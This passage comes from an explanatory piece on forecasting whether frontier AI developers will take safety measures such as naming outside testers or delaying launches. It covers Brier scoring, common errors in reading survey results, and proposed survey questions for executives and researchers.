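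Changes over time are a harder test than a single ranking, and the evidence from them is split. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after new leaders began to talk more about catastrophic risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh while Musk continued to issue warnings. xAI may have fallen partly because it did not answer the Institute's questionnaire, which it had always answered before.

With only nine companies, one unusual chief executive can change the result. The ranking is a reason to expect Anthropic to test its models more thoroughly than Mistral does, but the gap in their past testing is a better one.

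### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* measures how close forecasts came to what happened. If *f* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(*f* − *o*)².

Forecasters average this over all their forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

Suppose someone had read the 2023 survey and given each of the nine developers a 98% chance of having named outside testers by June 2026. Four had and five had not, so the average score would be

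(4 × 0.02² + 5 × 0.98²)/9 ≈ 0.53.

Predicting 50% every time would have scored less than half as badly. But the same survey-based prediction would have scored 0.0004, which is almost perfect, if it had covered only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four developers in the Index that Schuett and colleagues had named as AGI labs. If the question had been about independent reviews of safety tests, the score would have been 0.96 for either group. These scores differ because the forecast question changed, while the survey answer stayed the same.

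A forecaster can test whether a survey helps by writing down two forecasts for each event, one from past behaviour alone and one that also uses the survey, and comparing their average scores. In the illustrative example, forecasting 20% every time would give an average score of about 0.160. Using whether each developer called safety a top priority would improve this to 0.158, and using the statement to investors instead would improve it to 0.143.

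These improvements are small compared with the role of luck. It would take about 600 forecasts to show with reasonable confidence that the "top priority" answer helped, and about 230 to show that the statement to investors did. With nine developers and one new question per developer every six months, collecting 600 forecasts would take more than 30 years. Forecasters can learn faster by adding smaller questions that resolve more often, such as whether a system card names its outside testers or comes out on the day of the release.

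### Common errors

Most mistakes in using survey results come from skipping one of the five steps.

- Reading the share who agree as a probability. If 92% of experts think developers should pause in some situation, the chance that a developer will do so could still be 10%.

- Counting one opinion several times. Five independent answers with a ratio of 1.12 would raise a 20% forecast to 30%. If the same executive gives the same answer to five journalists, the forecast should stay at about 22%.

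- Forgetting what a company hasn't done. If careful developers often make costly statements and X has made none, X's forecast should fall a little, as the 14% in the table shows.

- Ignoring correspondence. A wish that society would do more safety research doesn't become evidence about X's next release because a forecaster has put it into a formula.

- Deciding what counts after the event. People who like a company will tend to call two weeks of outside testing an audit, and its critics will tend to say that it was not one.

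- Giving a result such as 21.8% when the likelihood ratio was a guess. "About 20%" is more honest, and it also makes clear that the survey hardly changed anything.

### Three questions that would predict better

A better survey would go to people at frontier developers who make or closely observe the decision. It would ask about their own company and include the cost of the safer choice. The first question is for those who approve releases:

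> Which test results would lead you to withhold your next flagship model for at least 30 days? How likely are you to see one of them? If you do, how likely are you to withhold the model?

Suppose an executive puts the chance of a dangerous test result at 25%, and the chance of holding the launch after such a result at 60%. The implied chance of a hold for that reason is 15%. If such a result then appears in a system card, a forecaster who trusts the executive should raise the estimated chance of a hold to 60%. The two answers also distinguish an executive who expects no danger from one who expects danger but would launch anyway. Both would probably give the same answer to a question about priorities.

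The next question is for whoever runs the company's testing:

> For your last flagship model, when did outside testers start work, when did they report, and when did staff across the company begin using it? What dates do you expect for your next one?

The answers would give a forecaster the company's past behaviour as well as its plan. If the company's testers reported three weeks after staff began using the last model, a plan to finish testing before staff use the next one would be a change, and the forecaster could later check whether the company followed it. Dates are also harder to exaggerate than attitudes, because the testers have their own records.

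The third question should go to both executives and the researchers who build and test the models:

> Suppose outside testers ask for four more weeks, and your closest rival has just released a better model. In how many out of 100 such cases would your company wait?

Unlike the 2023 expert survey, this question specifies what the company would have to give up for safety. It also asks what the company would do rather than what it should do. If executives say 80 and their researchers say 20, the researchers are probably closer, since they have less to gain from making the company look careful. But they may know less about how the final decision gets made, so a forecaster shouldn't ignore the executives completely.

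Executives would have a reason to answer carefully if an independent body kept the answers sealed until the events had passed, then published each company's average Brier score. A company that exaggerated its caution would get a worse score, and averaging over many questions would keep its individual answers private.
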